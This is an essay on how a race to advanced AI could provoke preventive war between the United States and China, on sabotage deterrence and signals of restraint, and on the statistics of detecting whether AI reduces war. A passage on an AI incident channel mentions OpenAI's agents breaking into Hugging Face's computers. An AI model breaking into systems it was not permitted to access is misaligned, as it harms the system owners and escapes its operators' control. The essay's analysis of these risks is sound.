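People who hope advanced AI will bring peace usually assume that both powers already have it. But shared forecasts, enforceable promises and strong defences take time to build, and one power will probably get the best AI before the other. Its rival may then expect to become much weaker and decide to fight while it still has a chance, even if war would become less likely once both powers had advanced AI.

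### When waiting is worse than fighting

Suppose a declining power and a rising power have ten years of benefits to divide, worth 100 a year. If they fight now, the winner takes all ten years. The declining power has an even chance of winning and would lose 50 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 to it. Next year, after the rising power has pulled ahead, the declining power's chance of winning will be only 20 per cent. War would then be worth 0.2 × 900 − 50 = 130 to the declining power, and the rising power will concede no more than that. Even if the rising power gives up everything this year, the declining power gets only 100 now and 130 later. That total of 230 is less than the 450 it expects from war now, so it fights, even though neither side has a secret or has made a mistake.

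This is Powell's mechanism, and it hurts the rising power too. If the rising power also loses 50 by fighting, it can expect 450 from war, compared with 550 from a peace that gives its rival 450. To offer that peace, it would have to guarantee the declining power at least 350 of the 900 still to come. Once it is stronger, it will have no reason to hand over so much. Even if the declining power bargained hard next year, its rival would fight rather than give up more than 230.

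The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining power's chance of winning fell to 20 per cent over six years, by five points a year, a large enough concession each year could keep the peace. If the shift happened within one year, peace would hold only if that chance fell no lower than about 44 per cent. Kreps wants a fast race to AGI because it would shorten the period of ambiguity, but a fast race that one side clearly won would also make the shift in power more abrupt.

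### How AI could shift power

AI might shift power abruptly if it could do the research that improves AI, because a lead of a few months could then grow into a much larger one. If that lead became a decisive strategic advantage, the declining power would have almost no chance of winning a war and could demand almost no share of what was in dispute. A state that breaks a treaty usually has to worry that others will stop trading with it or cooperating with it against common enemies, but a state that no longer needed the others would have little to fear from them.

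Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead. He thought it could use part of that lead to slow down and make its AI safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would let this happen without launching a preventive war. The plan creates the danger in Powell's example, because China would have to rely on American goodwill after losing the power to resist.

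A company might hold the lead rather than a government, but a rival might not care about the difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

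A government would rarely be certain that its rival was about to pull ahead. Suppose the declining power's chance of winning stays at 50 per cent if the rival fails to pull ahead. The table shows how likely the shift must be for attacking now to be the better choice.

| Cost of war to the declining power | Chance of the shift above which it should attack |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 300 | 33% |
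| 350 | 50% |
| 400 or more | It should never attack |

When a war would do little damage, doubt about the rival's progress does little to prevent it, since a one-in-five chance of falling behind is enough reason to fight. Even certainty of falling behind is not enough if the war would do more than 400 in damage, or four years of everything in dispute, as a nuclear war surely would. But these figures cover only the disputed benefits. If the government valued its independence at a further 500, and was sure that a rival that had pulled ahead would take that too, it would accept a war that did up to 650 in damage, even though losing the war would also mean losing its independence.

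Rendall and colleagues give reasons why a war over AI might not happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyber attack might not stop a rival's programme. The United States and China also seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly. They also think a race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

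The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its 1945–1949 monopoly on the atomic bomb. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but did not. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the first Soviet bombs did not threaten to make the United States permanently helpless, as some people fear a rival's superintelligence would.

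Several writers doubt that any lead in AI would be decisive. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive, and argues that new weapons and higher productivity would not by themselves give a country control of another's territory or government. A country also has to fund and manufacture an invention, and train its soldiers, before its army can use it. Rivals' spies might steal the leading country's methods before it could exploit them.

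A rival might also fail to see a decisive lead coming, which could avert a preventive war. But a government could also start such a war by mistake, if it thought its rival was much closer to superintelligence than it really was. Better information would correct that mistake, but if the lead were real, it would only make the danger clearer. In Powell's example, both sides know everything, and this does not prevent war.

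Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. *Demonstrating Restraint* places their article at the low end of opinion about the risk of preventive conflict. At the high end it places *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang.

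### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can use the danger of preventive attack to keep the peace. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert action or cyber attacks and then, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would gain by trying. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.

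In Powell's terms, the threat is meant to prevent the shift in power. Sabotage would also cost less than war, giving a government that feared falling behind an alternative to invasion. But sabotage might have to succeed repeatedly, whereas nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody uses the weapons. If each year's sabotage had a 90 per cent chance of holding the rival back, the chance of doing so five years running would be 59 per cent. The saboteur would also have to know when to act, and outsiders may struggle to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one.

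The state that is behind might also have less to lose from sabotage. In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller points out that it might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy the leader's more advanced one. A threat to retaliate in kind would not deter it, so the leader would have to threaten something worse, and a limited act of sabotage could then grow into a war.

### Three ways to discourage an attack

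Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that a motive for war leads to war only if leaders also decide that using force is a good idea. That decision depends on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He adds that China might not want to attack American laboratories. It could let the Americans do the pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to use faster. An attack would then damage the source of what China hoped to copy.

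One way to discourage a rival from attacking is to make an attack likely to fail. The leading country could harden, hide or defend its data centres, or build spare ones. These measures work without anyone believing a promise or a threat, but the country pays for them in advance, and tighter security could slow its own research. The attacker can also choose the weakest point, which might be a power line or a researcher.

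The second way is to threaten punishment. American nuclear and conventional forces probably do much to discourage a large missile attack on the country's AI industry. They are less useful against sabotage that looks like an accident, since a government cannot easily punish an attacker it cannot identify. A precise red line can make a threat more believable, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go. Governments could make escalation look more likely by putting data centres near civilians, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend the opposite.

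The third is to make peace more attractive. Mueller suggests joint AI projects, technology exchange, more openness about American aims, or even leaving some AI facilities exposed to attack. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals judge a state more by its actions than by its words. A government that raced as hard as it could would struggle to convince anyone that it meant no harm, and he does not expect restraint to change a rival's opinion much either. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. In Powell's example, however, the risen power must keep providing the rewards when it no longer needs to.

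### Four ways to signal restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. It models the problem with four games between A, which is about to get such an advantage, and B, which is afraid of it. Only A knows whether it is restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive, and would gain a great deal. A sends a signal that requires some sacrifice, and B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

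The games differ only in when A takes the loss from its signal and whether it can avoid that loss. Suppose an aggressive A would gain 300 from dominating B and lose 50 from war, and the signal carries a loss of 400.

| Signal | What an aggressive A gets by dominating B | What it gets by holding back | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: A pays a penalty only if it breaks its promise | −100 | 0 | Holds back |
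| Sunk cost: A pays now, whatever it does later | −100 | −400 | Dominates B |
| Instalment cost: A pays later, whatever it does | −100 | −400 | Dominates B |
| Reducible cost: A pays a deposit now and recovers it by holding back | −100 | 0 | Holds back |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because A pays them whatever it does, so they give it no reason to hold back. They also don't reveal A's intentions, because an aggressive A would pay more to look harmless than a restrained A would. A restrained A would pay up to 50 to avoid a war, since war would cost it that much. An aggressive A would pay up to 350, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate B.

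Deposits and tying hands can keep the peace only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain by dominating B. Both kinds of A then send the signal and hold back, so B never finds out which one it faces. The signal can separate them only if an aggressive A is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than be bound. B would recognise this A by its refusal to send the signal, and attack it.

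A restrained government may also become aggressive after an election, or once it has the power to dominate. In the model, B waits only if the probability of such a change is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If B would lose 50 from war and 1,000 from domination, it will accept at most a 5 per cent chance.

Penalties for breaking a promise to an adversary would be hard to make large enough to deter an American president. Voters might not punish the president, and foreign governments might have little power left to do so. New laws could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but they would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by machines.

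The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country as a deposit and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy them. But chips that seem very valuable today might be worth little to a country with a vast AI economy, which might also be able to take them back by force. One suggestion is to deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical objects.

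The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI that refused to help with it. Adversaries would need proof that this AI could not be altered and that no other powerful AI was hidden. Every later system that the AI helped build would also need the same restriction. The restriction would be dangerous if it also prevented people from correcting a mistake in the AI's goals. Another idea is to build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, but each side would look for ways to fool them. Even announcing new controls on AI weapons could alarm a rival, which might take the controls as evidence that such weapons were close.

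*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about cases in which adversaries are unsure what will happen. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that A will get it if it is possible, and a 30 per cent chance that A would then use it against B. The risk of domination is 7.5 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent B will accept. If modest signals of restraint lowered the chance that A would use its advantage against B to 15 per cent, the risk would fall below 4 per cent and B would wait. A might therefore only have to make bad intentions seem less likely, without proving that its intentions are good. If B expected to catch up, the reassurance might not have to last for ever.

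### Sharing the gains

The United States and China might avoid a preventive war by agreeing to share the wealth from AI, but expecting great wealth is not enough. Suppose AI would multiply the wealth available after the first year by ten, from 900 to 9,000. If the winner of a war could take all the wealth, the declining power would still do better to fight now, since fighting would be worth 0.5 × 9,100 − 50 = 4,500 and waiting only 100 + 0.2 × 9,000 − 50 = 1,850. If war would destroy the extra growth, fighting would be worth only 450, and the declining power would do better to wait.

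The second result depends on the declining power keeping a 20 per cent chance of winning a war, which forces its rival to concede a share. If the rival gained a decisive advantage, the declining power would lose that chance and could expect nothing after the first year, however rich the world became. It would need a guarantee of its share before the shift in power. Programs that verify each other's promises might one day provide one, if both sides could be sure that the programs controlled the weapons.

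Sharing the technology itself would be safer, because power would shift less. In Powell's example, if chips or AI models handed over this year kept the declining power's chance of winning at 45 per cent instead of letting it fall to 20, that power could accept peace without any promise about later income. But the rising power would have to give up most of its lead, and its rival could use the technology for weapons. American export controls aim to prevent this kind of sharing.

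Research on keeping AI under human control would be easier to share. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, since the result could be disastrous for everyone. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research might also show that a government did not want a race. It would do less to ease the fear that a rival with perfect control of its AI would use it to dominate others.

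The United States and China may not yet be in the kind of race that would lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that "US-associated actors" have constructed almost all of the race narrative. The American government has also allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. But if Chinese officials came to believe the United States was racing, they might feel forced to race too.

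The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel would not bind a power that had pulled ahead, but it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

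### Signs that the danger was rising or falling

The most useful measure would be how far the balance of power was likely to shift within the next year. If the leading Chinese models stayed a few months behind the American ones, and each side could soon copy the other's advances, neither would have much reason to attack. A widening gap would be more worrying, especially if the leader's AI was doing most of the research that widened it. Besides comparing test scores, analysts would need to know whether the leader could find the other side's nuclear weapons or greatly outproduce its arms factories, because a large lead on a test might give no military advantage.

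Governments' beliefs would be even better evidence, though many of them would stay secret. In 1914 Moltke said that Germany should fight before Russia finished rearming. If officials began to speak of AI in the same way, naming a year after which their country could no longer defend itself, the danger would be serious even if their forecast was wrong. Such evidence would also help explain a war over Taiwan, which could start for reasons unrelated to AI.

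A state's response to an attack on its AI facilities would show whether deterrence by sabotage was working. If it repaired the damage and accepted limits on its research, the threat of sabotage might be preserving the balance of power. If it retaliated against power grids or military bases, sabotage would be making war more likely. Guards and concrete around data centres would be harder to interpret, because a government might add them to discourage an attack or to prepare for retaliation after attacking a rival.

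The danger of war would probably be falling if the leading power gave up something it could not easily take back. It might put a large share of its computing power under another country's control, or let inspectors look for hidden data centres. Its rival's response would show whether this had worked. If the rival stopped planning strikes on AI facilities and invested in projects that would pay off only after the leader had pulled ahead, it would be risking its own money on the leader keeping its word.

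## How could we tell whether AI was making war rarer?

Even if the world survives the years in which one power pulls ahead, a long peace afterwards would be weak evidence that AI had helped. Great powers fight each other so rarely that decades can pass without such a war by chance.

### Why counting wars takes so long

Suppose a war between great powers breaks out once every 50 years on average, which is a chance of about 2 per cent in any year. The table shows how likely a given length of peace would be if AI changed nothing and if AI halved the risk.

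| Years without a war | Chance at the old rate | Chance at half the rate | Odds in favour of the halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 1.22 to 1 |
| 50 | 37% | 61% | 1.65 to 1 |
| 80 | 20% | 45% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 150 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 |

Researchers usually reject luck as an explanation when it would produce a result less than 5 per cent of the time. At the old rate of war, peace would have to last about 150 years to meet that standard. After 20 peaceful years, a person who began by thinking it equally likely that AI had halved the risk or left it unchanged would be only 55 per cent confident that it had halved. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the halving would take 300 years of peace. A war would not settle the question either, since one war in 20 years favours the old rate over the halved one by only about 1.6 to 1.

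These figures depend on knowing the old rate, so it matters whether war had already become rarer after 1945. If great powers were already fighting only once a century before advanced AI arrived, luck could plausibly explain about 300 years without a war between them, instead of 150.

### The dispute over the peace since 1945

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind, including war between great powers, has declined over the centuries. He calculated that if those powers had kept fighting each other as often as they did from 1495 to 1945, there would have been a one in a thousand chance of only one such war, the Korean War, in the next 65 years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that with a 2 per cent chance of war each year, 70 years of peace would occur by luck about 24 per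 cent of the time.

The two results differ so much mainly because they use different base rates. Pinker's figure implies a war about every seven years, which fits a count of all wars between great powers. Braumoeller's rate fits only the very largest wars. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he said that these happen once or twice a century and that we would have to wait 150 years after the last one to be sure of a change. Pinker's calculation is good evidence that great powers fight each other less often than they did in earlier centuries, but it doesn't show whether another world war has become less likely.

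Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether luck could explain the calm. He used the Correlates of War, a standard data set, which lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Clauset kept each war's start date but replaced its death toll with one drawn at random from the list. He repeated this many times to create simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed.

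His later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average until 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But 62 per cent of the invented histories also contained a stretch of 64 years with no more than five large wars, as few as the real world had after 1940. Clauset estimates that if large wars continue at the post-war pace, it will take another 100 to 140 years before the pattern is statistically distinguishable from luck. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

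The rate of large wars fell by half, but the test could not distinguish the drop from chance. If AI halved the rate again, the same method could miss the effect for a century. Clauset claims only that any change after 1945 was not dramatic. He told Nautilus that a model that included who fought, where and why might need less time to detect a change.

Other researchers find a change. Michael Spagat and Pinker objected that nobody should conclude war is unchanged without directly comparing the periods just before and after 1945. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of an improvement. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for breaks without choosing a date in advance and found them in the 1830s, around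 1910, around 1950 and in 1994. Both studies concern how deadly wars were, so they do not show that wars became less frequent.

The answer also depends on whether researchers divide deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little evidence of a decline in the raw numbers but finds one after adjusting for population. Pinker prefers the adjusted figure because it approximates a person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that the adjustment assumes a larger population anywhere makes every war bigger, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Population has grown so much since 1800 that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline.

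A lull in war after advanced AI arrives might be real, rather than luck, and still not last. In July 2020, Reiter (2020) ended *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a review of Braumoeller's book, by observing that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia's conflict with Ukraine. If new wars began at Clauset's average rate of one every 1.91 years, a gap that long would very rarely occur by chance. Yet Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 19 months after the review.

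### What the latest conflict figures measure

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden publishes the most widely used current figures. *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record, compared with two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in the year. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds, including 76,500 civilians killed in one-sided attacks, many of them in Sudan.

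Most of these conflicts have little to do with war between great powers. In 57 of the 65, a government was fighting an armed group. The other eight were between states, including India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, but none had great powers on both sides. UCDP counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, so a border clash that kills 25 soldiers adds as much to the total as the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025.

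The count also varies with the definition. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. It counts the fighting among Iran, Israel and the United States as one conflict. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses Uppsala's data but gives a death toll of more than 255,000.

AI improved quickly between 2023 and 2025, while the number of conflicts between states rose from two to eight. Hardly anyone would conclude that AI caused the increase. Russia had already invaded Ukraine before 2023, and governments did not yet have the binding agreements or shared forecasts that are supposed to keep the peace. If the number falls back to two by 2030, that will be equally poor evidence that AI has made the world more peaceful.

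### Disputes and near misses

Militarised disputes are much more common than wars. If a group of rivals had four a year and AI halved the rate, we would expect about ten in five years instead of 20. At the old rate, ten or fewer would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so researchers could detect the change within five years.

But disputes and wars do not always have the same causes. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier study of trade and militarised disputes, but looked at wars instead, and found no effect. Wars are so rare that the study could have missed an effect, but it is risky to assume that whatever reduces disputes also reduces wars. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), Braumoeller reports that, leaving aside the world wars, the median rate at which states started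 conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a war with each other.

AI could also change how dangerous each dispute is. If great powers have 40 disputes a year and one in 2,000 becomes a war, the yearly chance of war is 2 per cent. Halving the number of disputes would not help if AI also gave leaders less time to think and doubled the chance that each dispute escalated. Machines might instead cause more incidents, but ones that governments find easier to ignore. If surveillance improves, researchers will also hear about incidents that would once have gone unrecorded. A fall in disputes is therefore better evidence that war is becoming less likely if the share of disputes that turn deadly falls too.

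Near misses are closer to what we want to measure. Braumoeller's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when one man aboard a Soviet submarine decided against using a nuclear weapon. If one near miss in ten led to war, and wars came every 50 years on average, near misses would come every five. Fifteen years without a near miss would then be as hard to attribute to luck as 150 years without a war. But nobody knows the true ratio, and historians disagree about how close particular crises came to war. Governments also hide their near misses. Few people outside the Soviet navy knew about the submarine incident until decades later, so 15 apparently calm years might have included near misses that were still secret.

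### Pairs that adopt AI at different times

Researchers could compare pairs of rivals that start using a particular AI system, such as one that monitors a border, with similar pairs that have not yet done so. Suppose disputes fall from ten to six a year per 100 pairs in the first group, and from ten to eight in the second. Something else was probably reducing disputes in both groups, so the researchers should attribute only two of the first group's four fewer disputes to the system.

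This works only if disputes in both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. Governments that agree to share a monitoring system may already be making peace, in which case researchers would wrongly attribute the drop in disputes to the system. They can check whether disputes were already falling faster in the first group before the system arrived. Better evidence would come from cases where something unrelated to the rivalry determined the timing, such as a factory fire that delayed delivery to some borders and not others.

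It also matters whether one or both rivals have the technology. When only one has it, they may be going through the shift in power that leads to preventive war. That shift may be over once both have it. A study that combined the two kinds of rivalry could find no effect even if AI first made war more likely and then less likely.

Great powers are hard to study this way. Six of them form only 15 pairs, and they may all adopt general-purpose AI within a few years of each other, which would leave no unaffected pairs for comparison. Changes in one pair can also affect another. A power that can no longer surprise one neighbour might turn on a different one. The comparison would then show a benefit even though the total number of disputes had not changed. Clauset raises a similar possibility about the years after 1945, when Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the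 Middle East and Southeast Asia.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign which pairs of people get an AI, so prior goodwill cannot explain the result. Each pair would divide a sum of money, and either person could choose to fight, which would destroy part of the money and award the rest by chance. Some pairs would get an AI that verified each side's strength, some would get one that enforced promises, and the rest would get no help. If fights fell from 40 to 20 per cent of games, about 80 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

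Such an experiment can show which obstacle to peace the AI removes. An AI that only verifies players' strength should prevent fights when strength is secret, but not when one player is about to become much stronger and cannot commit to restraint. If it prevented both kinds of fight equally well, the bargaining theory would need revising.

The experiment cannot measure how often governments would go to war. The players risk a few dollars, have no voters or generals to satisfy, and know that the experimenter will enforce the rules. The rules may also determine the outcome, as they did when language models played crisis games. A negative result would be more informative than a positive one, because if people would not rely on an AI's verification with $20 at stake, there would be little reason to expect governments to rely on it when their survival is.

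### Asking experts

Forecasts are the quickest evidence to collect. Researchers could ask specialists for the chance of a war between great powers by 2050, and how that chance would change if the powers had a particular AI system. The answers would show what informed people expect and which mechanisms they find convincing. But they would summarize existing evidence rather than add new evidence about AI, and nobody could check them for decades.

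The wording of the question can also mislead. Suppose experts put the chance of war at 10 per cent if two powers sign a treaty that AI monitors, and at 20 per cent if they don't. The difference may only reflect that friendlier governments sign treaties. It would be better to ask how likely war would be if the same two governments signed the same treaty but a technical fault delayed the AI by ten years. Experts could also predict how many disputes will occur next year between pairs of powers with and without AI monitoring. Their accuracy would give some indication of how well they understand AI's effects, though disputes are different from a world war.

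### Nuclear weapons, alliances and politics

Nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from 1945, and NATO from 1949. If war did change around 1950, we cannot tell from the date alone which of them caused the change, or whether exhaustion after two world wars did. AI's effect on war will be just as hard to separate from the effects of whatever else changes in the same years.

Nuclear powers are also likely to be among the first to adopt advanced AI. Suppose nuclear-armed pairs have two disputes a year for every 100 pairs, other pairs have ten, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80 per cent of the pairs with AI have nuclear weapons, but only 20 per cent of those without AI do, the pairs with AI will average 3.6 disputes per 100 and the others 8.4. AI will seem to have more than halved disputes, even though it prevented none. Researchers have to compare nuclear pairs with nuclear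 pairs, which was hard in the satellite study.

Allies raise the same problem, because they share technology with each other and seldom fight. Comparing one pair of states before and after they adopt AI removes differences that stay fixed, such as geography, but not the effect of a new alliance signed in the same year. Changes of leader can help separate the effects of politics from those of AI. If two rivals keep the same AI systems after an election and their disputes suddenly return to the old level, the previous leaders were probably responsible for much of the calm. If disputes stay rare under several governments that dislike each other, the case that AI reduced them is stronger.

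Nuclear weapons and AI may not have separate effects on the risk of war. AI that found hidden submarines could weaken deterrence, and AI that prevented false alarms could make it safer. In both cases AI would act by changing the effect of nuclear weapons, so no calculation could separate their contributions to peace. Researchers could still ask whether otherwise similar nuclear rivals had fewer dangerous crises with a particular AI system than without it. They should choose their measure of a dangerous crisis before the system arrives, because different measures have easily led to opposite conclusions in the debate over the years since 1945.
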